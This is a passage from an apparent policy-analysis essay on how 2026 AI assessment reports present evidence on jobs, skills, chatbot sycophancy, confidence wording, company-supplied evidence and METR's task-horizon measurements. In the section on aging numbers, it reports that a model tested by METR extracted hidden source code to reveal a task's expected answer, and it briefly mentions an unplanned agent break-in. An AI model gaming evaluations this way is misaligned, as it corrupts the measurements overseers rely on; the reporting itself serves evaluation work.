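The researchers ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, and divided the ranking into fifths. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while cleaning is not. Exposure does not show whether a particular employer uses AI, and the researchers could not look this up because the firms in the ADP data are anonymous.

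The headline result is a 19% "relative decline" in the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. For every 100 of these workers in November 2022, there were about 89 by June 2026. In the other three fifths of occupations, there were about 110 workers of the same age for every 100 at the start. If the first group had grown at the same rate, it would also have reached 110, and 89 is 19% less than that.

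Employment of young people in the more exposed occupations fell by 11%, and nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A relative decline of 19% could even occur without any fall, if employment in the exposed group stayed at 100 while the other group grew to 123. The 19% figure therefore doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs to AI. The gap opened mainly through reduced hiring, so few of them seem to have been dismissed.

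Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the researchers see no sign of widespread displacement.

The gap among the young has widened from 15%, on data up to July 2025, to 19% now, measured by the same method. The first version of the study had a headline figure of 13%, but that came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. Comparing that 13% with the new 19% would make the gap appear to have widened by six percentage points instead of four.

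### How much of the gap is due to AI

Interest rates are a rival explanation, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018. Employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth, or 17.8 points less after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. The test is imperfect because the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, whereas many exposed jobs are in offices.

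A slump confined to the technology industry is also an unlikely cause, since excluding computer occupations hardly changes the result. The pandemic explains more of the decline, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and some of the later fall only reversed that boom. The relative position of young workers in these occupations fell by about 30 points from its peak in mid-2020. About 13 of those points returned it to its pre-pandemic level, and the other 17 came after ChatGPT's release.

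Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and controlling for education shrank the gap from about 18 points to 9. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the gap shrank from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. Or AI may affect them through their education, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. In that case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

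The 19% describes the employers in the sample and may not hold for the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in a large national survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly on education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, but it has not been resolved.

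The best evidence that AI plays some part comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude hand over whole tasks or work on them with it. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over, a pattern that interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, says there is not yet a definitive answer on whether AI is the cause. That conclusion is right, and a report that quotes the 19% figure should include it.

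### Denmark, and the missing rise in unemployment

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers directly whether they used AI instead of inferring it. In late 2024, about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces answered their survey. All worked in one of 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development, journalism and teaching. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

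Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's pay had changed since November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also did not differ from other workplaces in hiring or employment, including of people early in their careers.

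An assessment that reported only the effect on pay would miss changes in the work itself. Roughly 17% of users reported entirely new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, and about 8% did even where employers took no initiative. Many teachers, for example, now have to detect AI-written homework. Users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation.

Anthropic's economists ranked occupations by the tasks for which people actually use Claude and found no systematic rise in US unemployment in the most exposed ones, according to the news site TechInformed. They did find tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) put the relative decline at 14% but call it "barely statistically significant". They add that errors in the survey data, or young people staying in their old jobs, could also explain it. Because Anthropic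 sells the technology, similar findings from others are useful. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that several studies have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

| Study | Who is compared | What is measured | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations | Number employed | Data to June 2026 | 19% relative decline |
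| Humlum and Vestergaard | Users and non-users of chatbots, and their workplaces, within exposed occupations | Earnings, hours, hiring | Data to December 2024 | No detectable effect |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Workers in more and less exposed occupations | Unemployment, hiring of the young | Published March 2026 | No rise in unemployment, hiring possibly 14% lower |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Slower hiring does not necessarily raise unemployment in an occupation, because statisticians usually classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer, and may not be unemployed at all if they are waiting tables or back at university.

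The Danish study does not support the United Nations report's claim that the same technology has different outcomes under different institutions, though the claim is plausible in general. The report bases it on a contrast between the Danish results and the American decline of "roughly 15%" in early-career employment in exposed occupations. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that this employment has also declined in Denmark, and they point out that Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones.

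The main difference is that the American study compares occupations, while the Danish one compares people and firms within the same occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline among young workers was not concentrated in firms that had adopted chatbots. This is the strongest evidence against attributing the American gap to AI, since one would expect a technology to eliminate jobs first at the firms that use it.

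The Danish comparison is not conclusive, however. If an employer without chatbots leaves a junior post empty because AI may soon do the work, that employer still counts as unaffected. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero, but they argue, based on several other checks, that any spillover to firms and workers without chatbots has been small.

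The Danish records stop 18 months before the American ones, and AI agents have become much more capable since then. The Danish results therefore cannot be used to judge 2025 or 2026. But the difference in dates does not explain why the decline already visible in Denmark was no worse at firms with chatbots.

### One set of findings in three reports

Assessments describe this evidence differently. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues began their summary of the labour market with reassuring research from the United States and Denmark, which found "no relationship" between AI and overall employment. They then added that multiple other studies found declining employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, but did not give the size of the decline.

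Their wording is less careful later. They write that some studies suggest AI adoption "is disproportionately affecting junior workers", although the American payroll study measured exposure and does not claim to have identified a cause. They also write that adoption and exposure "had no effect" on aggregate employment, which is a stronger claim than having found no relationship, because a study can miss a small effect.

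In July the United Nations panel began with a figure for young workers, then gave the Danish results and the explanation about institutions. In its economic chapter the panel calls the Danish effects "macroeconomic", but a comparison of users with non-users cannot measure AI's effect on a whole economy. Yet in its list of evidence gaps the panel says current research "does not allow a clear conclusion" about the shape of labour-market effects. The list is closer to the truth, but a minister who reads only the earlier passage will come away thinking the effects have been explained.

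The AI100 report followed in November and, by Infobae's account, gives the newer 19% together with the comparison to less exposed peers.

The 15% and 19% figures differ because the revised study appeared in August, after the UN panel had published. The order of the findings is a matter of emphasis, and so is the missing number in the February report, since Bengio's team could have quoted the 13% or 16% from earlier versions of the payroll study. The panel's explanation, however, is an inference that the Danish study contradicts, and newer data would not have prevented it.

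Similar numbers can also come from different measurements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (a yearly survey of the field, separate from AI100) states that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024. Unlike the 19%, this is an actual fall in a single occupation, over a shorter period and with no comparison group, so it does not confirm the earlier figure. Anyone who quotes either figure needs to give the occupations, the starting date and the comparison.

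### Skills and judgement

Human autonomy is harder to study than employment because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. They instead study things it depends on, such as whether people keep their skills and check a machine's output. They can run experiments on these, unlike on employment, though the experiments are usually short.

In a mathematics experiment described in the United Nations report, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI. Students with a tutoring system that gave hints and led them through the steps did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected from their practice, whereas the tutoring system reduced this harm. Practice scores alone would therefore have given the impression that both tools worked. The experiment suggests that the design of a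 tool matters, so its result should not be reported as an effect of AI in general on learning.

In another experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions from an AI system. Bengio and colleagues report that people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Only the finding about effort can come from random assignment, because researchers can decide how much effort a correction takes but not people's attitudes. The finding about attitudes is a correlation, and people who like AI may differ in other ways that make them less careful.

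The evidence on doctors is weaker in design but comes from real work. Three months after AI support was introduced, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the same months, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. Bengio and colleagues do not give the number of clinicians or patients, and they leave unclear whether 6% means percent or percentage points. If doctors used to find tumours in 30% of patients, a drop of 6 percent would bring the rate to about 28%, while a drop of 6 percentage points would bring it to 24%, a loss of one detection in five.

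The study of critical thinking is correlational. Among 666 participants, those who used AI tools more scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking, and statistical analysis suggested that the link was cognitive offloading, the habit of handing mental work to a device. But people who dislike hard thinking may simply use AI more. Because participants rated themselves, heavy users may also only be more candid about their habits. Bengio and colleagues rightly call this research nascent, but their summary in bold type, that AI use "may negatively affect critical thinking in some contexts", does not indicate how much the underlying studies differ in design.

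Together, the experiments are good evidence that people check less and learn less when a tool makes it easy not to. Researchers don't yet know how long the loss of skill lasts or whether practice reverses it. Losing some skills may not matter, just as few people regret being slow at long division. The loss matters more for a doctor, who has to notice when the software is wrong and work without it when it fails.

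### Flattery and companion apps

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they give answers that suit a user's stated views at the expense of accuracy. Researchers can measure this by testing the model alone, as in the experiment with warm-sounding models, but they have to follow users over time to measure how sycophancy affects them.

Most of the public evidence on the gravest harm consists of individual cases. The United Nations panel writes that sycophantic behaviour "has been linked to" severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and mentions court cases over chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal users. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue. Both statements can be true, because a transcript may show that a chatbot encouraged one person's delusion but cannot show how often this happens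 or how that person would have fared without the chatbot. Still, "linked to" is a poor phrase for a report, because some readers will take it to mean "caused" and others "happened at the same time as".

Company data can show how many users have signs of a problem without showing that the product caused it. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which Bengio's team converts to roughly 490,000 of 700 million people. It found signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%, or about a million people. Any group of 700 million will include many people who are psychotic or manic in a given week, whether or not they use a chatbot. The figure still helps with planning, since it shows how many vulnerable people a company's safeguards have to handle. Showing harm would require comparing ChatGPT users with similar people who do not use it.

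The evidence on companion apps, some of which have tens of millions of users, is also mixed. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity, ahead of companionship. Several studies have found that heavy users are lonelier, more dependent on the app and less involved with other people. Others have found that chatbots reduce loneliness, and according to the United Nations report, the short-term relief is about the same as from human company.

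These findings are compatible. Lonely people may turn to the apps more, in which case heavy users would be lonelier on average even if the apps helped them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which existing vulnerabilities tended to drive heavier use of AI. An app may also comfort someone for an evening but leave them more isolated after a year, because they stop ringing their friends. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and an afternoon's experiment is too short to detect the second.

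Longer-term studies are only starting to appear. One of the first found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. It deserves more weight than a survey of heavy users, but an average effect of zero can hide serious harm to a small group. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use a companion app for several months and measure their loneliness before and after. They could hardly ask people at risk of psychosis or suicide to do the same, so evidence on those most at risk will probably have to come from companies' records and from doctors.

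## Stating confidence and keeping findings current

Report writers have to tell ministers how sure they are of each finding and how soon it may be out of date. Everyday words convey confidence badly. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

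### Words with fixed meanings

Calibrated language gives each word a stated meaning. The IPCC uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and authors choose a level by judging how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. Likelihood is the probability of a particular outcome, and authors state it only where they can estimate it. For example, someone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who has only glanced at a bent coin might also say 50%, but with very little confidence.

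British intelligence analysts share a list of seven terms, known as the probability yardstick, and can rate their confidence separately.

| IPCC term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
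| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | 0–5% |

The same number can get a different word on each scale. The laboratory trial for Active Site gave a roughly 86% probability that AI gave novices some benefit. An IPCC author would call that likely, and a British analyst highly likely. The word "unlikely" is easier to misread. For the IPCC it covers 0 to 33%, but in a British assessment it means a chance of between one in four and about one in three, which is high enough to prepare for.

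The NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, used the yardstick in its May 2025 assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. It judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not keep up. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027.

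Readers can check that last judgement against events because it has a number and a date. The Hugging Face break-in may not have been the kind of attack the NCSC meant, since no attacker had planned it. Even if it was, one case does not prove the analysts wrong, because about three in ten events with a probability of 25 to 35% should happen. To judge the analysts, one would have to check that rate across many events they called "unlikely".

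The discipline is easily lost outside formal assessments. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said it was "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, a phrase that is not on the yardstick. Readers also forget the definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues ran experiments with sentences from IPCC reports and found that people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, and that printing the number beside the word helped.

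### Plain words, gaps, forecasts and scenarios

The introduction to the 2026 International AI Safety Report does not set out a confidence scale like the IPCC's, which covers both agreement and the strength of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues instead use ordinary phrases such as "plausible" and "most experts agree", the second of which describes only agreement. Some words also change meaning within the report. In the list of key developments, agents "reliably" complete half-hour programming tasks, meaning that they succeed 80% of the time. The chapter on capabilities describes "reliable automation" of long or complex tasks as infeasible, partly because an 80% success rate is too low for many professional uses.

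To make up for the missing confidence scale, the report lists the evidence gaps in each section. For example, testers can rarely prove that a system is unable to do something dangerous, because the result depends on how the request is worded and which examples are used. Describing the gap is more helpful than a "low confidence" label because it gives the reason for the doubt and suggests what research would reduce it. But a minister can't tell from a list of gaps how far to trust the findings above it.

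Forecasts can express uncertainty in numbers, which are more informative than the word "possible". The median forecast in a Forecasting Research Institute survey was that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030, which anyone can check then. Forecasts can also show how much people disagree. In a pilot study, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record of prediction. The figure rose to 18% (presumably for the superforecasters, since the specialists were already at 20%) if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

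The OECD describes four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, but doesn't assign them probabilities. Each scenario comes with an explanation and a historical parallel. For example, passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, whereas DNA sequencing improved ever more quickly. In the slowest scenario, AI systems can do tasks that take a person hours but still make basic errors. In the fastest, they match human remote workers.

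Scenarios are useful to a ministry that wants to know whether a policy would work in several possible futures. But readers may think all four scenarios are equally likely, or settle on the middle two because they look moderate. The slowest scenario also describes systems much like those of late 2025. Each further year of progress makes it less plausible, but writers who gave it no probability can't show that change by lowering a number.

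Fixed scales let readers compare findings across chapters and editions, and find out later whether the writers were overconfident. But agreeing on a level for every finding takes time. Climate scientists can base many of their probabilities on long records and physical models. Nothing comparable exists for loss of control, so a probability would only summarize the writers' opinions, and people might quote it for years as if someone had measured it. Plain words avoid that false precision, but they make it hard to show that the writers were wrong.

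Numbers also let readers catch mistakes that they couldn't find in a phrase like "rapid gains in efficiency". Bengio and colleagues write that developers may be reducing the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six every year. They add that if the upper figure held, models would need 10 to 100 times less by 2030. But a factor of six every year compounds to about 1,300 over four years, and a range of 10 to 100 fits a yearly factor of two or three.

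Reports on AI would probably do best to use both confidence levels and probabilities. Writers could give every finding an IPCC-style confidence level, which requires judging the evidence but not estimating a probability. They could keep probabilities for dated events that someone can check, and name the forecasters.

### How far to trust companies' evidence

Confidence in a finding also depends on who produced the evidence, and much of the evidence about advanced AI comes from the companies that sell it. In the 2025 edition, Bengio's team uses an asterisk to mark work published by an AI company, as well as preprints (papers released before peer review) where at least half the authors work for a for-profit AI company. The asterisks in the 2026 edition fit the same rule. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents about their own models have one, but the AlphaFold 3 paper, which Google DeepMind researchers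 published with others in the journal *Nature*, does not.

The asterisk is therefore a narrower warning than it looks. It does not mark peer-reviewed research by company staff or university studies that a company paid for, and it does not mean that a result is wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite three sources for the estimate that AI assistants make programmers 20 to 30% faster at certain tasks, and two have asterisks. A study without an asterisk found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was helping. The difference may come from the tasks, but readers who notice the asterisks know which results to examine more closely.

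Marking sources in a reference list cannot make up for evidence that companies keep to themselves. The UN panel points out that officials mostly see the data that developers choose to share. It also reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and it describes the institutions that could do so independently as "embryonic".

METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has come closest to doing this work, and its experience in 2026 shows how much the work depends on the terms of access. In February, Anthropic argued in a public risk report that the danger from AI doing AI research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. The argument rested largely on a survey of 16 employees, and METR noted that it also relied on internal tests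 and monitoring that the public could not see.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. But when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text and could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to regard such an evaluation as formal oversight.

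### The redacted assessment

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after spending about 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewing some 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes the result at length (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

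The full report had about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only what kind of access it had, that there were redactions, and whether a finding depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

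That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence could increase the risk it describes. But withholding it leaves outsiders with findings of very different quality. The best supported is that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The claim that AI caused most of this speedup is weaker, because the public evidence for it includes interviews and staff surveys that METR calls hard to interpret. The weakest is that METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted that analysis, and METR's view of it changed several times as more data came in.

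METR also read both the public and the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August, a comparison outsiders can rarely make. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

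Nothing in the public sentence was false. "Less than two" and "about two" can describe the same estimate, but they give a minister different impressions. Assessors who rely on company documents should therefore worry more about wording and omission than about invented figures.

A common rule is to believe companies more readily when they admit something against their interest. This helps little here because Anthropic's interest is unclear. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may attract investors as well as alarm regulators. METR is not fully independent either. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, and it needs their goodwill for future access.

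A scientific assessment can still cite METR's estimate. The estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's summary of itself, and less than a study whose data anyone can reanalyse. The wording should reflect this, for instance by stating that METR "saw unpublished data that other researchers cannot check".

### How quickly a number ages

The February 2026 report used evidence published before December 2025, including for its finding about half-hour programming tasks. Someone reading that finding in December 2026 needs to know how the researchers measured it to work out whether it still holds.

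The method is METR's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers pay skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and record how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The researchers fit a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for humans:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

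The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works. The 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took to get through the British test network, by contrast, is the agent's own running time. The professionals also come to each task without background, as a new employee would, so somebody who knew the project might need much less time. And the tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check of the result, which is rare in office work.

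A model's time horizon depends greatly on whether it is measured at a 50% or an 80% success rate. In December 2025 The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on the same tasks. Bengio and colleagues' half-hour is an 80% figure, so "reliably" allows for one failure in every five attempts. That failure rate is too high for payroll software, though it may be acceptable where a programmer checks everything.

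The United Nations report puts the doubling time of such task lengths at four to seven months. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubled every seven months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubled every four. Half an hour in December 2025 would therefore become between 1 hour 40 minutes and 4 hours in December 2026.

Even the starting point has changed. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and in March it corrected an error in its calculations. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's figures as of 6 October 2026, now gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes instead of 27, although the model itself had not changed.

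| 80% horizon in late 2025 | A year later, doubling every 7 months | A year later, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, as in the February report | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| 49 minutes, on METR's revised figures | 2 hours 40 minutes | 6 hours 30 minutes |

Measured task lengths have grown faster than most of these projections. Metavert reports that METR put the 80% horizon of the best public models at about an hour and a half between mid-February and mid-March 2026. The half-hour figure was well out of date within six weeks of publication, although some of the difference comes from METR's revisions. In April an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 3.1 hours, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.7. If task lengths kept doubling every four to seven months after that, they would reach roughly 7 to 12 hours by December, and a minister still relying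 on February's half-hour figure may be wrong by a factor of 14 or more.

That last range is a projection, because METR's test has stopped working well for the newest models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Models can also cheat. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one task. The model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, and by early October it had published no 80% figure for any model newer than Mythos Preview.

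The rate of change may be a better guide than the latest number. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip writes that policymakers "should watch the slope of the curve more than our current point on it". That is good advice for planning, but the slope is uncertain too, as the gap between the table's columns shows. A finding would stay useful longer if it gave both the latest number and the rate of change, along with the date and the success rate. For example, writers could state that agents tested by November 2025 completed half-hour software tasks in about four out of five attempts, and that the task length they could handle at that success rate had been doubling every four to seven months. A reader a year later could then estimate the current length from those figures.

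### Shorter reports and their cost in review

Some delay is unavoidable, because without a cut-off date there is nothing fixed to review. Two months is short for a text with so many outside reviewers. Anthropic allowed itself one month for its August risk report, and thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this now "seems like quite a while".

The quickest way to update a report is to add a note at the front, as Bengio, the chair, did in the 2025 edition about test results OpenAI had just announced for o3. The note took almost no time, but it gave his own interpretation of the results and left the chapters unchanged. Readers had to work out for themselves which findings it affected.

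Interim updates, such as the two that Bengio's team published in 2025, can do more to keep findings current. A narrow update gives reviewers less to read, but readers may assume that the findings it leaves out still stand, when no one has re-examined them since the last full edition.

The UN panel plans to update its report through the year and to add thematic briefs as events require. Its unedited brief on the OpenAI agents came out less than four weeks after OpenAI's detailed technical report, which left little time to check a long document written by the company under scrutiny. The panel was still right to wait for that document, because OpenAI's July statements had left out the earlier warning signs.

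METR's web page goes furthest in keeping findings current, because the researchers can add a model as soon as they have an estimate they trust, usually after at least one or two weeks of work. But early estimates can be wrong. In March, METR corrected its 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, and by then officials could already have quoted the higher number. A page like this needs a public log of changes, which METR keeps, and anyone who cites it has to give the date they read it.

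Assessors could also reduce the need for updates by printing, beside each important finding, the release date of the newest model tested and the result that would overturn the finding. The reviewers would approve both along with the main text. An official could then see that a finding was out of date without waiting for the next edition.

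## Writing for policymakers without recommending measures

A minister who knows how far to trust a finding will usually want to know what to do about it. Both international AI reports state that they will not recommend measures. They are still meant to be useful to ministers, so they have to present findings in a way that helps ministers decide without telling them what to choose.

### Where the rule comes from

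Bengio and colleagues state in their opening pages that the 2026 report "does not make specific policy recommendations", which leaves room for general advice. In the conclusion they rule out advice of any kind by calling the report "not prescriptive about what should be done". The United Nations report gives the UN panel's formula as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

That formula comes from the climate panel, the IPCC (2010), which used the same words to describe the information it aims to provide. Under its governing principles, reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though authors may have to deal objectively with factors that affect how particular policies work. An author can therefore estimate what a carbon tax would cost and how far it would cut emissions, but cannot advise a government to introduce one.

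According to Mahony, in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, one of the IPCC's working groups openly debated policy alternatives for the first assessment, which ran from 1988 to 1990. Several developing countries objected. They had fewer people in the IPCC than rich countries did, and they did not want it to become the main place for working out climate policy. In 1990 a separate committee took over the negotiations for a UN climate convention, and the IPCC increasingly presented itself as a scientific body. The rule against recommending measures was thus partly a settlement about who decides policy. The UN similarly divides work on AI between its panel and the Global Dialogue.

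Governments have disagreed ever since about what counts as prescription. For the IPCC's third assessment, published in 2001, scientists drew a chart known as the "burning embers" to help governments decide what level of climate change was dangerous, a word the convention uses without defining it. The chart's blurred colours showed the scientists' estimates of how much warming would cause different kinds of damage. A US government reviewer thought that even implying there was enough evidence to decide what was dangerous came close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the chart put the danger too far off. For the next edition, a German reviewer wanted more discussion of a 2°C limit, while an American one found the whole chapter too prescriptive. Mahony concludes that writers have to renegotiate the line between relevance and prescription as circumstances change.

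Intelligence agencies have a similar norm. In *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), Sherman Kent argued that analysts should work close enough to policymakers to understand their needs, but not so close as to lose objectivity. An analyst who has argued for a policy has a motive to report that it is working.

The American rules are now in a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. They date from 2007 and were revised in 2015 and 2023, according to the agencies' web page *IC Analytic Standards*. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts must not shape an assessment for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". But they should also cover "factors affecting opportunities for action", and they may not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of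 being wrong. So an analyst can tell the president that sanctions would probably slow a rival's arms industry within a year, and leave the president to decide whether to impose them.

Two features of the American system would be useful for AI reports. Analysts must separate evidence from their own assumptions and judgements, and they can take complaints about political bias to an ombudsman. Bengio and colleagues don't mention an ombudsman when they describe how they work. Intelligence analysts do have one advantage, which is that they serve a single government and usually know what it is trying to achieve, while an international AI report goes to dozens of governments with different aims.

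### Four roles for an expert

The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He illustrated them with the example of a visitor asking where to eat in an unfamiliar town. The table also shows how each kind of expert might answer a minister worried about fake sexual images.

| Role | Answer to the visitor | Answer to the minister |
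|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Explains the principles of nutrition | Explains how image generators work |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are open | Answers factual questions, such as whether labels help people recognise fakes |
| Issue advocate | Recommends one restaurant | Calls for a ban on apps that undress people in photographs |
| Honest broker | Hands over a guide to all the restaurants | Sets out a ban, labels, safer training data and existing law, with the costs of each |

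An advocate narrows policymakers' options, while an honest broker widens them or at least makes them clearer. Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts claim only to report the science while using it to push for one option.

Neither AI report uses Pielke's terms, but both mainly claim the arbiter's role. Bengio and colleagues set out to give governments an evidence base, and the UN panel's task is to document where scientists agree and disagree. The UN panel also acted as an honest broker when it set out options in its brief on the OpenAI agents. Bengio's team comes close in the chapter on risk management, which has tables of 37 practices, from bug bounties to whistleblower protection. But many of these are steps for companies, so a minister would learn more from the chapter about companies' choices than about a government's.

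### How the 2026 report avoids recommending

The tables list practices in alphabetical order, so none appears to rank above another. This is an easy way to stay neutral, but it gives officials no guidance on where to start.

Most sections on risks and safeguards end with "Challenges for policymakers", which typically describes a tension between two aims without recommending how to resolve it. In the labour section, for example, the challenge is to support displaced workers without stalling productivity growth. In the section on biological risks, it is whether to restrict freely available biological AI tools or to support their development. The most careful wording is "whether and how" to act, which keeps the option of doing nothing. Almost any technology has benefits and risks to balance, so naming the trade-off helps a minister only if the section also indicates roughly how large the benefits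 and risks are.

By listing evidence gaps, the report suggests research without recommending that anyone fund it. But these lists can also include advice. In the section on fake content, Bengio and colleagues write that "there is a need for multiple pathways" for detecting or reporting incidents, which is a sensible proposal but not a gap in the evidence.

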